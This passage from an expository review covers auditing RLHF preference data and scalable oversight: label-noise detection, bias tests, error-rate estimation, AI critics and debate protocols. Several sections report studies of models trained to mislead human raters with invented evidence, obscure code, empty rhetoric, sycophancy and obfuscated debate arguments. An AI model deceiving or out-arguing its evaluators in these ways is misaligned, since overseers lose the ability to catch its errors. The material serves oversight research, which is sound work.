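From their annotators' explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels: plain mislabelling, highly subjective questions, differences in the criteria raters used, differences in how strictly they applied the same criteria, pairs in which both answers were harmful, and pairs in which both were false or irrelevant. Reading every pair to identify its source would take far too long, so their "source-aware cleaning" rule uses the level of agreement as a stand-in:

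| Models that agree with the label | Share of harmlessness pairs | Share of helpfulness pairs | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 7% | Swaps the label |
| 1 to 3 | 31% | 14% | Drops harmlessness pairs, keeps helpfulness pairs |
| 4 to 7 | 39% | 37% | Keeps the pair |
| All 8 | 22% | 42% | Keeps the pair |

The rule drops harmlessness pairs with low agreement because many of them had two bad answers. It keeps helpfulness pairs with low agreement because disagreement there more often reflected taste. Overall, it swaps about 7 percent of the labels and removes about 8 percent of the pairs.

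To test the rule, Yeh and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the original data and another on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 prompts, and the copy trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77 percent of them. With three other training methods, the figure was 71 to 73 percent. The rule did better than ten alternatives. One used GPT-4o to find the errors, and another removed every pair on which no model agreed with the label.

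This is reasonable evidence that the cleaned data was better by the standards of current AI judges. It doesn't show that the rule removed systematic errors, because the judges may share the committee's biases. The reported accuracy at predicting held-out preferences also rose, from 72 percent for the original model to 83 percent for the one trained on the cleaned data, but each model was tested on its own test set. That comparison is harder to interpret, since labels that agree with reward models are easier for another model to predict.

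One of the weaker alternatives used eight models trained on HH-RLHF itself. A detector trained on the labels it checks can learn the raters' mistakes and then fail to flag them. Even with outside models, Yeh and colleagues suggest using the committee to direct human work. Raters would recheck any label that all the models contradict, and pairs on which the models disagree with each other would go to additional raters.

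#### Tracing a bad result back to the labels

Influence functions start from examples of good judgment and estimate which training pairs pull the reward model away from them. Min and colleagues applied this older statistical method to preference data. They first collect a small validation set with labels they trust. For each training pair, they then estimate how the reward model's loss on the validation set would change if that pair counted slightly more during training:

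$$\text{influence of pair } i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $i$, which describes how training on the pair would change the model's parameters. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far a given gradient moves the parameters. A positive result means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted validation examples.

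The exact calculation is impossible for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and computing the influences then took about 90 seconds.

They tested influence functions by planting errors in a set of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs. In one experiment they changed 6.6 percent of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.2 percent to favour sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen planted error ranked above a randomly chosen unaltered pair 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50 percent, and simpler statistical detectors reached about 60 percent. Influence functions also found more of the planted errors than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

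On the original HH-RLHF labels, human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The ranking is therefore much better than random selection for choosing which pairs to review. But the checkers judged 38 of the top 100 to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties, so the ranking doesn't justify changing labels automatically.

The main difficulty is that the validation set has to reflect the error the auditors are looking for. To find a preference for length, Min and colleagues chose validation pairs in which the better answer was concise. Validation sets of only 50 pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the researchers took the validation pairs from a different public dataset, the ranking figure dropped to 62 percent. So 50 pairs labelled by a pharmacist might help locate other mistakes about medicines,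 but someone must first suspect that the data contains such mistakes.

#### Estimating an error rate for each example

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small trusted set to estimate how likely raters are to be wrong about each individual answer. Their method works with ratings of single answers, such as thumbs up or down, and estimates two rates. One, $\mu$, is the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down, and the other, $\nu$, is the chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs-up. If raters approve a share $a$ of some group of similar answers, the share that is really good is

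$$\frac{a - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

For example, if 70 percent of the answers got a thumbs-up, and raters reject 10 percent of good answers and approve 40 percent of bad ones, then (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 60 percent of the answers are actually good.

Nobody knows the two rates in advance, and the noisy ratings alone generally aren't enough to work them out. Pan and colleagues train a network to guess both rates for every answer, then use the guesses to reconstruct the true ratings. They compare the reconstructed ratings with the trusted set using optimal transport, a method that matches one collection of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. The distance is larger when two answers differ more in meaning or in rating, so training pushes the network towards rates that make each reconstructed rating similar to trusted ratings of similar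 answers.

This improves on methods that assume one error rate for the whole dataset, and Pan and colleagues report that it beat earlier noise-correction methods. However, their proof requires $\mu + \nu$ to be less than 1 for every example. Suppose lay raters reject 70 percent of the right answers about grapefruit and approve 70 percent of the wrong ones. The two rates add to 1.4, so the proof doesn't cover the kind of systematic error that matters most. An auditor would still need another way to find such topics.

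### Looking for patterns in the ratings

A list of suspicious pairs may contain hundreds of examples of the same mistake. Finding their shared cause saves work and helps identify errors that no detector ranked highly.

#### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or the raters may just like length. Researchers can separate these explanations with a counterfactual pair, in which a rater or reward model is given two versions of the same answer that differ in only one feature.

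Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by adding padding, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, cancels out changes that come from rewriting itself, such as a more polished tone.

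The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. They also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same large preference dataset. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39 percent of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

The correlation between the amount of a feature in an answer and the human choice averaged −0.12, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. For the reward models, the average correlation was +0.36, so they had learned to reward features that people tended to mark down when they saw them in isolation.

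Some of this preference was visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none. The preference for jargon was so slight that an auditor reading individual pairs would probably miss it, but the reward models strongly favoured jargon. The imbalance doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since the answers with jargon may have been better in other ways.

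Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, exaggerated the feature in the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Training on these extra pairs reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and left scores on a general reward-model test almost unchanged. The average hides large differences:

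| Feature | Exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many broad claims, few specifics | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Length | Padding without new information | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Excessive agreement and praise | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | Prose turned into a list | +4.7 points |

Before training against these features, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. The training made the models penalise both features too much. An auditor should therefore measure how people respond to a feature before treating a reward model's preference for it as an error.

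The human votes have limits as a reference. People can judge whether padding makes an answer worse, but a majority of three lay raters would probably still choose the confident answer about statins. For that case, an auditor could ask a pharmacist to confirm the facts, write the correct answer in a confident and a tentative version, do the same for the wrong answer, and show raters all four combinations. If they often choose a confident wrong answer over a tentative right one, but rarely choose a tentative wrong answer over a confident right one, confidence is deciding their votes. (All of Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests used single questions in English, so they may also have missed biases that develop during a conversation.)

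#### Finding features nobody thought to test

Counterfactual pairs can only test features that someone has already listed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts the list from the data. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data using a few features at a time, then learns 32 recurring differences between answers, about four of which apply to a typical pair.

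The features start out as numbers, so a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if those judgments don't match the feature. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

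The method found a pattern in HH-RLHF that closely resembles the statin example. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Some of those answers were presumably just evasive. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, even though the raters only wanted it to help where it could.

The strongest pattern in Chatbot Arena was a dislike of refusals. Refusing reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found that one answer had usually refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, and its other abilities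 didn't change measurably. Whether a particular refusal is right can be a question of values, but the experiment shows that the method can find the pairs responsible for a behaviour.

A readable description can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, and the examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. The description alone might suggest that the raters didn't care about the environment, but three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The labels on those pairs may all be right, but a reward model could still learn from them to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

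The 32 features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they left much of what drives the ratings unexplained. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, like mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. An auditor might use the method to discover that raters favour confident answers, but couldn't use it to identify which confident answers are false.

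*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) offers another way to summarise a dataset, by prompting language models to compress its preferences into written principles. These principles can also expose annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The written principles also missed the dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but running both methods costs little compared with collecting new ratings.

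#### Strain that affects many raters at once

All these methods look for patterns in the prompts and answers, but some errors may depend on raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material might all shift in the same direction.

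If a share $f$ of the ratings comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that answer rises by $f\delta$. With a fifth of the ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At a penalty strength of 0.25, fully optimised training would multiply the odds of the validating answer over the other by about 1.6.

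More ratings from the same workforce won't remove the shift, and they add less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for people who work in groups of $n$ and whose judgments have correlation $\rho$ within each group:

$$\text{effective number of raters} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the ratings are equivalent to about 48 independent opinions. By the same formula, sampling by batch makes an audit less informative. If auditors checked 3,000 pairs by taking 200 from each of 15 raters, and errors within a rater's work had the same correlation, the sample would be equivalent to about 144 independent checks. Finding no errors would then put an upper bound of about 2 percent on the error rate, instead of 0.1 percent.

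An auditor would look for the effect in real ratings by testing whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same time. The analysis would have to account for changes in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, since any of these could produce a similar drift. It would also need timestamps and rater identities. Datasets often include timestamps, but they identify raters less reliably and usually don't record what each rater had read before. A developer that runs its own rating process could do a simpler test by giving raters some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift.

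Rater strain is not yet an established cause of bad labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no results from real preference data. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation, and the correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Their proposed pilot study would use the outputs of three public model checkpoints to test whether the measurements work, but it wouldn't test whether strain changed anyone's ratings.

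### Estimating how many errors remain

After checking the suspicious pairs and correcting for known patterns, auditors still need to know how many errors they missed. The most direct way to estimate this is to check another random sample, this time from the pairs that the detectors didn't flag. Suppose auditors check the 20,000 most suspicious pairs in a dataset of a million and find 6,000 errors. They then check 3,000 random pairs from the remaining 980,000 and find six errors. That suggests about 1,960 errors remain, so the ranking led the auditors to about 75 percent of the total. With only six errors in the sample, the true number could be from about 700 to 4,300.

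#### Comparing two audits

A random sample can't account for errors that the auditors fail to recognise when they read them. Having two teams audit the same pairs separately gives some information about those. Suppose the first audit finds 80 errors and the second finds 60, and 40 of the errors appear on both lists. The second audit found half of the first audit's errors. If it found the same share of all errors, its 60 must be about half the total:

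$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{80 \times 60}{40} = 120$$

Together, the audits found 100 different errors, so about 20 remain. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 15 errors in either direction. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The calculation assumes that the second audit is no more likely to find an error the first audit found than one it missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a dataset contains 100 easy errors, which each audit finds 90 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. Each audit then finds about 100 errors, and the two lists share about 82. The formula gives a total of 122, although there are 200. If there were another 500 errors that neither team could recognise, the estimate would still be 122.

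The estimate can be too high when the audits have different strengths. If one team finds 90 percent of 100 medical errors and 10 percent of 100 coding errors, and the other team does the reverse, they share only about 18 errors and the formula gives a total of 556 instead of 200. Making a separate estimate for each topic solves this. Within a topic, it helps to choose competent auditors who make different kinds of mistakes, such as a pharmacist working from a drug database and a doctor working from clinical experience.

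False alarms also inflate the estimate. If ten of the errors that only the first team reported are actually correct labels, and so are ten that only the second team reported, removing them lowers the estimate from 120 to about 88. The teams should therefore work without seeing each other's results, then settle disputed cases before applying the formula.

#### Planting known errors

Auditors can also estimate how many errors they miss by having someone else hide known errors in the data. If the auditors find 45 of 50 planted errors, their recall (the share of errors they find) is about 90 percent. If they also find 180 real errors, the dataset probably has about 200 real errors in total. The sampling formula works here as well. If the auditors find all of 60 planted errors, they can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 5 percent of errors like those.

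The result applies only to real errors that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Experiments on noisy ratings often plant errors by swapping a random share of the labels, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol. Many of these swaps are easy to spot because they mark a bad answer as better than a good one. If auditors find 90 percent of the swaps but only 50 percent of the real errors, the 180 real errors they found imply a total of 360, not the estimated 200.

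Planted errors should therefore imitate specific systematic errors, as they did in the influence-function experiments, where the same detector was worse at detecting sycophancy than length bias. For medical questions, a pharmacist could take pairs that earlier audits had corrected, restore the original wrong labels and hide these pairs among new ones. The audit should report recall separately for each kind of error, and someone has to keep a list of the planted labels so that they don't end up in the training data. Planted errors can only represent mistakes that the person planting them already knows about.

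## Errors that the auditors cannot see either

Auditors can't plant some mistakes, because nobody involved has the knowledge, time or access to recognise them. These mistakes stay in the data after an audit, and each one rewards a model for predicting the audited process's judgments instead of the truth.

For questions about statins, a developer can usually hire a better auditor. A pharmacist corrects the lay raters, and a specialist in drug interactions can check the pharmacist. This stops working when the model becomes better than any specialist the developer could hire. Then nobody can supply a reference judgment for the hardest cases, so correcting ratings will work only if errors the auditors can't see are rare and training doesn't make them more common.

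Training on the corrected ratings will probably at least increase the share of errors that the auditors cannot recognise. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers per 1,000, and the auditors can recognise 80 of them. Training removes 90 percent of those 80 and none of the other 20. The model now gives 28 wrong answers per 1,000, and the auditors can recognise 8 of them. Their recall has fallen from 80 percent to 29 percent, although they are as skilled as before. If they also prefer some of the 20 unrecognised wrong answers to the correct ones, training will make those errors more frequent.

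*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. It predicts that optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that many of the mistakes will look unlike human ones, which would make reviewers' experience less useful.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving said that a program trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns bad habits that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Auditors whose skill doesn't improve are in much the same position as the weaker opponent.

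### When wrong answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this effect, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The reference judgments came from readers without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

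They trained one reading model against a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that raters approved | Raters' overall error rate |
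|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The raters worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

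The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test, even though it passed 58.3 percent of the official ones.

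Later work has undermined the claim that ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages off after fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), when the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the main thing it could still learn was to sound persuasive.

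Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they removed the full passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

The critics had limited computing power and didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text, and that a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that hiding the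 passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source.

That defence is reasonable for the reward model but less so for the policy, which also lacked the passage. The experiment is best read as evidence about a policy that guesses confidently because it lacks the information to answer correctly, when raters struggle to check its answers. It doesn't show what a policy with that information would do. The corrected run is encouraging on that point, since the policy became more accurate once both it and the reward model could read the evidence.

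*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of its responses, a 48 percent increase. On the Marketplace tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). A careful reader can often spot these, so better auditors could probably correct many of the ratings.

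### More time, expertise and tools

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an indirect way to test methods for finding errors that nobody can see. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models can't, give non-specialists some form of help, and grade them against the specialists' answers. For example, they could test whether a tool helps lay raters reach the pharmacist's verdict on statins. They would still have to guess whether the same tool would help the pharmacist find errors that no specialist can see.

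The simplest way to help auditors is to give them more time, but they may use it to convince themselves of a wrong answer. In the second study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators who knew that a model was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong.

Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then showed the ratings to experts. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They could also revise their own ratings, and they did so about as often after seeing a planted error (21 percent) as after seeing a correct AI rating (17 percent). An audit that recorded only changed labels would therefore miss many objections, so it should ask for them separately.

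Tools can give an auditor more evidence, but the auditor still has to know what to check. The programming raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run any test they liked, but the wrong programs still passed the tests they thought of. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A tool that detects deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss the errors that ordinary training produces.

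### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads a prompt, another model's answer and any sources, then lists specific objections to the answer and where each one applies. The auditor checks every objection and changes the label only if one holds up. In the statin example, a critic might flag that the answer treats all statins alike and suggest looking up simvastatin. A lay auditor who could not have found the mistake alone can then confirm it in an interaction table. *Scalable Oversight: A Rater Assist Approach*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes work that tests this kind of help on fact-checking, where the truth is less disputed than in most judgments of quality.

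Combining several critics produced one of the largest recent gains. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. As with the two audits earlier, comparing the systems' lists couldn't have revealed those seven.

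Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when auditors combine critics. If each of five critics independently objects to 10 percent of correct answers, at least one will object to about 41 percent of them ($1 - 0.9^5$). The auditor then has to reject those objections without dismissing the valid ones.

Experiments that did count false alarms show how much they vary:

- In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught at least 99 percent of planted errors on average, whether they saw a short or a long record of how the work was done. With the longest records, however, they wrongly rejected correct work 21 percentage points more often. They had become stricter, without getting better at telling good work from bad. Some models didn't show this effect. The experiment treats errors that a model has concealed as a separate question.
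- In *ACT as Human* (2025), models reviewed labels on images and text, and people checked the ones they flagged. With the same amount of human checking, GPT-4o's flags on a set of about 50,000 small photographs included 2,805 correct labels, compared with 4,866 for a random selection. On a harder set of about 8,000 car photographs, the difference was only 594 to 704.

These results cover what the critics flagged, but the quality of the data depends on the label a person assigns after reading the criticism. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items with reliable reference answers. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and recognising dangerous plans by AI agents. Without help, the majority verdict of three raters was right on 62.5 percent of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model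 was right on 65.3 percent. The raters were right on 12.7 percent of items where Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 78 percent accuracy. Both were wrong on the other 22 percent, where no method of choosing between them could have helped.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help other than a pure critic. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy was little changed, at 61.7 percent with Sonnet and 64.5 percent with Gemini. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, however, both raised accuracy by over 30 percentage points.

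On the items that Sonnet had got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent when Sonnet helped them. On the items that Gemini had got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent when Gemini helped. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its lower-ranked suggestions was correct, raters seldom picked the correct one. On one dataset about deception, they did so only 11 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that they compared groups without establishing that the help caused the differences.

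If it did, the result is a serious problem for audits, because an aided auditor may correct more labels overall but fewer of the ones that the AI also gets wrong, and those errors will remain. A second AI model is only a partial substitute for an independent person, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with the raters' errors. It would be sensible for auditors to record a verdict before they see any criticism, so that the developer keeps both judgments, though the developer would still have to decide which one to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average slightly worse than relying on the better source throughout.

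### Debate between models

Debate adds a second model to attack the first one's case. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes a setup in which a human judge must choose between two answers to a question. Two models argue for opposite answers and can respond to each other. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

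The first study in *Confirmation bias* provides some support for this. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, so they may also have rejected more correct answers. *Confirmation bias* also reanalyses an earlier, more optimistic experiment and finds that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

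Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater makes a false argument that the honest one can't refute. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problem. The dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the opponent could demand to know where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Irving said in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution, and that debates between current models become less accurate after a few turns, so experiments with today's models may not show how debate would work with much stronger ones.

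In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlined how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The argument requires human judges to reliably reward correct answers, which the institute expects to be among the hardest requirements to meet. It worries mainly about systematic errors, such as those that occur when an argument exploits human biases. In mathematics, developers can compare judges' verdicts with the truth, but in other fields they can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all share the same mistake.

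### Letting one debater overrule people

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a debate that allows for some systematic human errors. He starts with a debate that would give safe answers if people made no mistakes, or only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which questions those are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false:

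1. Alice and Bob receive the statement.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the questions people might have to answer. He may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all such questions.
3. Alice and Bob argue, breaking the statement down into smaller questions that a person can answer.
4. If the debate reaches a question that Bob has marked, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
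5. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after Bob's replacements.

If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, meaning how often each one comes up, and $R(x) = 1$ means that Bob has marked question $x$, the limit in step 2 is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(R(x) = 1\right) \le \varepsilon$$

The limit is just large enough for Bob to correct every human mistake. Suppose Alice defends a false statement that seems true only because people are wrong about drug interactions. If people are wrong on at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and give the right answers. Alice then faces a judge who makes no mistakes, and by assumption she loses. The auditors don't need to know where their own errors are, because training rewards Bob for finding them.

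Bob can also replace correct answers, which makes true statements harder to defend. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single human answer, Bob can always defeat it. If it depends on a majority of answers and people agree with her on all of them, she needs more than 200 answers to keep her majority after Bob changes 100. If people had already answered 100 of them wrongly, she would need more than 400. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives an $\varepsilon$ fraction of errors.

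Writing down Bob's rule for every possible question would be impractical, so Irving suggests using Cliff, a copy of Bob saved after he sees the statement. Whenever a question for a person comes up, the developers ask Cliff whether to mark it, then reset him so that earlier questions can't influence him. They also test him on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't mark too many. Cliff must work out his whole strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. Real debaters also have limited ability, so they can only mark groups of questions that they can describe efficiently. Questions about drug interactions are easy to describe as a group, and many systematic errors may be too, but Irving isn't confident about what the protocol can guarantee in this case.

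### The questions debaters steer towards

The fraction $\varepsilon$ depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. People might be wrong on only 1 percent of natural questions, but debaters could learn to turn nearly every dispute into one of the questions people get wrong.

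How much worse the error rate can get depends on how far the debaters shift the questions. If no question comes up more than $k$ times as often in debates as it does naturally, then

$$\text{error rate in debates} \le k\,\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, the error rate can reach 10 percent after a tenfold shift and 100 percent after a hundredfold shift. An audit of ordinary ratings has the same weakness. It can estimate the error rate on past prompts from a random sample, but a trained policy may write mostly the kinds of answers that the auditors judge badly.

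Measuring $\varepsilon$ on the induced distribution would avoid this problem. Developers can always learn that distribution by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But the induced questions may be strange ones on which nobody knows how reliable people are, and the questions may change as training continues. The limit on human error remains an assumption whichever distribution developers choose.

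A commenter on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a theory of human error also needs to include the state a person is in. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation tends to push their errors in one direction. Judges could therefore make few errors on a question in a survey but many on the same question after a skilled debater has flattered them.

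### Setting the allowance for human error

Irving wanted an assumption about people that researchers could test by experiment. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, replied that he didn't see how anyone could test $\varepsilon$. For many important questions, there is no source of true answers that researchers or auditors could compare with the human ones.

Dai also doubted that many true statements would survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human judge with a perfect one that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one particular program, only a tiny fraction of all possible questions is relevant to it, so Bob could reject every relevant answer and stay within his limit. Irving's reply didn't address this analogy. Ratings raise a similar concern, because if drug interactions make up 1 percent of all questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent,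 Bob can overrule people on the entire subject. The protocol would then reject both false and true claims about drug interactions, except for true ones that Alice could prove some other way.

To help measure $\varepsilon$, Irving suggested comparing the ordinary judges' answers with those of larger teams with more expertise and time, which can give better answers in some cases. This requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard. Even if the larger team is right wherever the two disagree, the comparison gives only a minimum for $\varepsilon$. If specialists spend a week on a random sample and overturn 2 percent of the judges' answers, the true error rate is probably at least about 2 percent, but it could be much higher, because the specialists may share some of the judges' mistakes.

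His second suggestion was that developers raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option was not "amazing", but he expects that developers will have to set many safety limits this way. They would learn how much human error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error there is. If the system stops being useful above 1 percent and people are wrong on 3 percent of questions, the guarantee fails, and the developers would have no direct way of finding out.

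## Correcting, dropping or modelling the errors found

Irving's allowance covers errors that nobody can locate. When auditors flag a label as suspicious, they can reverse it, delete the pair, give it less weight, send it to a better rater, or keep it and model how the rater errs. The best choice depends mainly on how often the flagged labels are actually wrong, which can vary widely between topics in the same dataset.

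### Reversing, deleting or rechecking

Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs are wrong. A detector catches 80 percent of the wrong labels and also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 4,000 wrong labels and 4,750 correct ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

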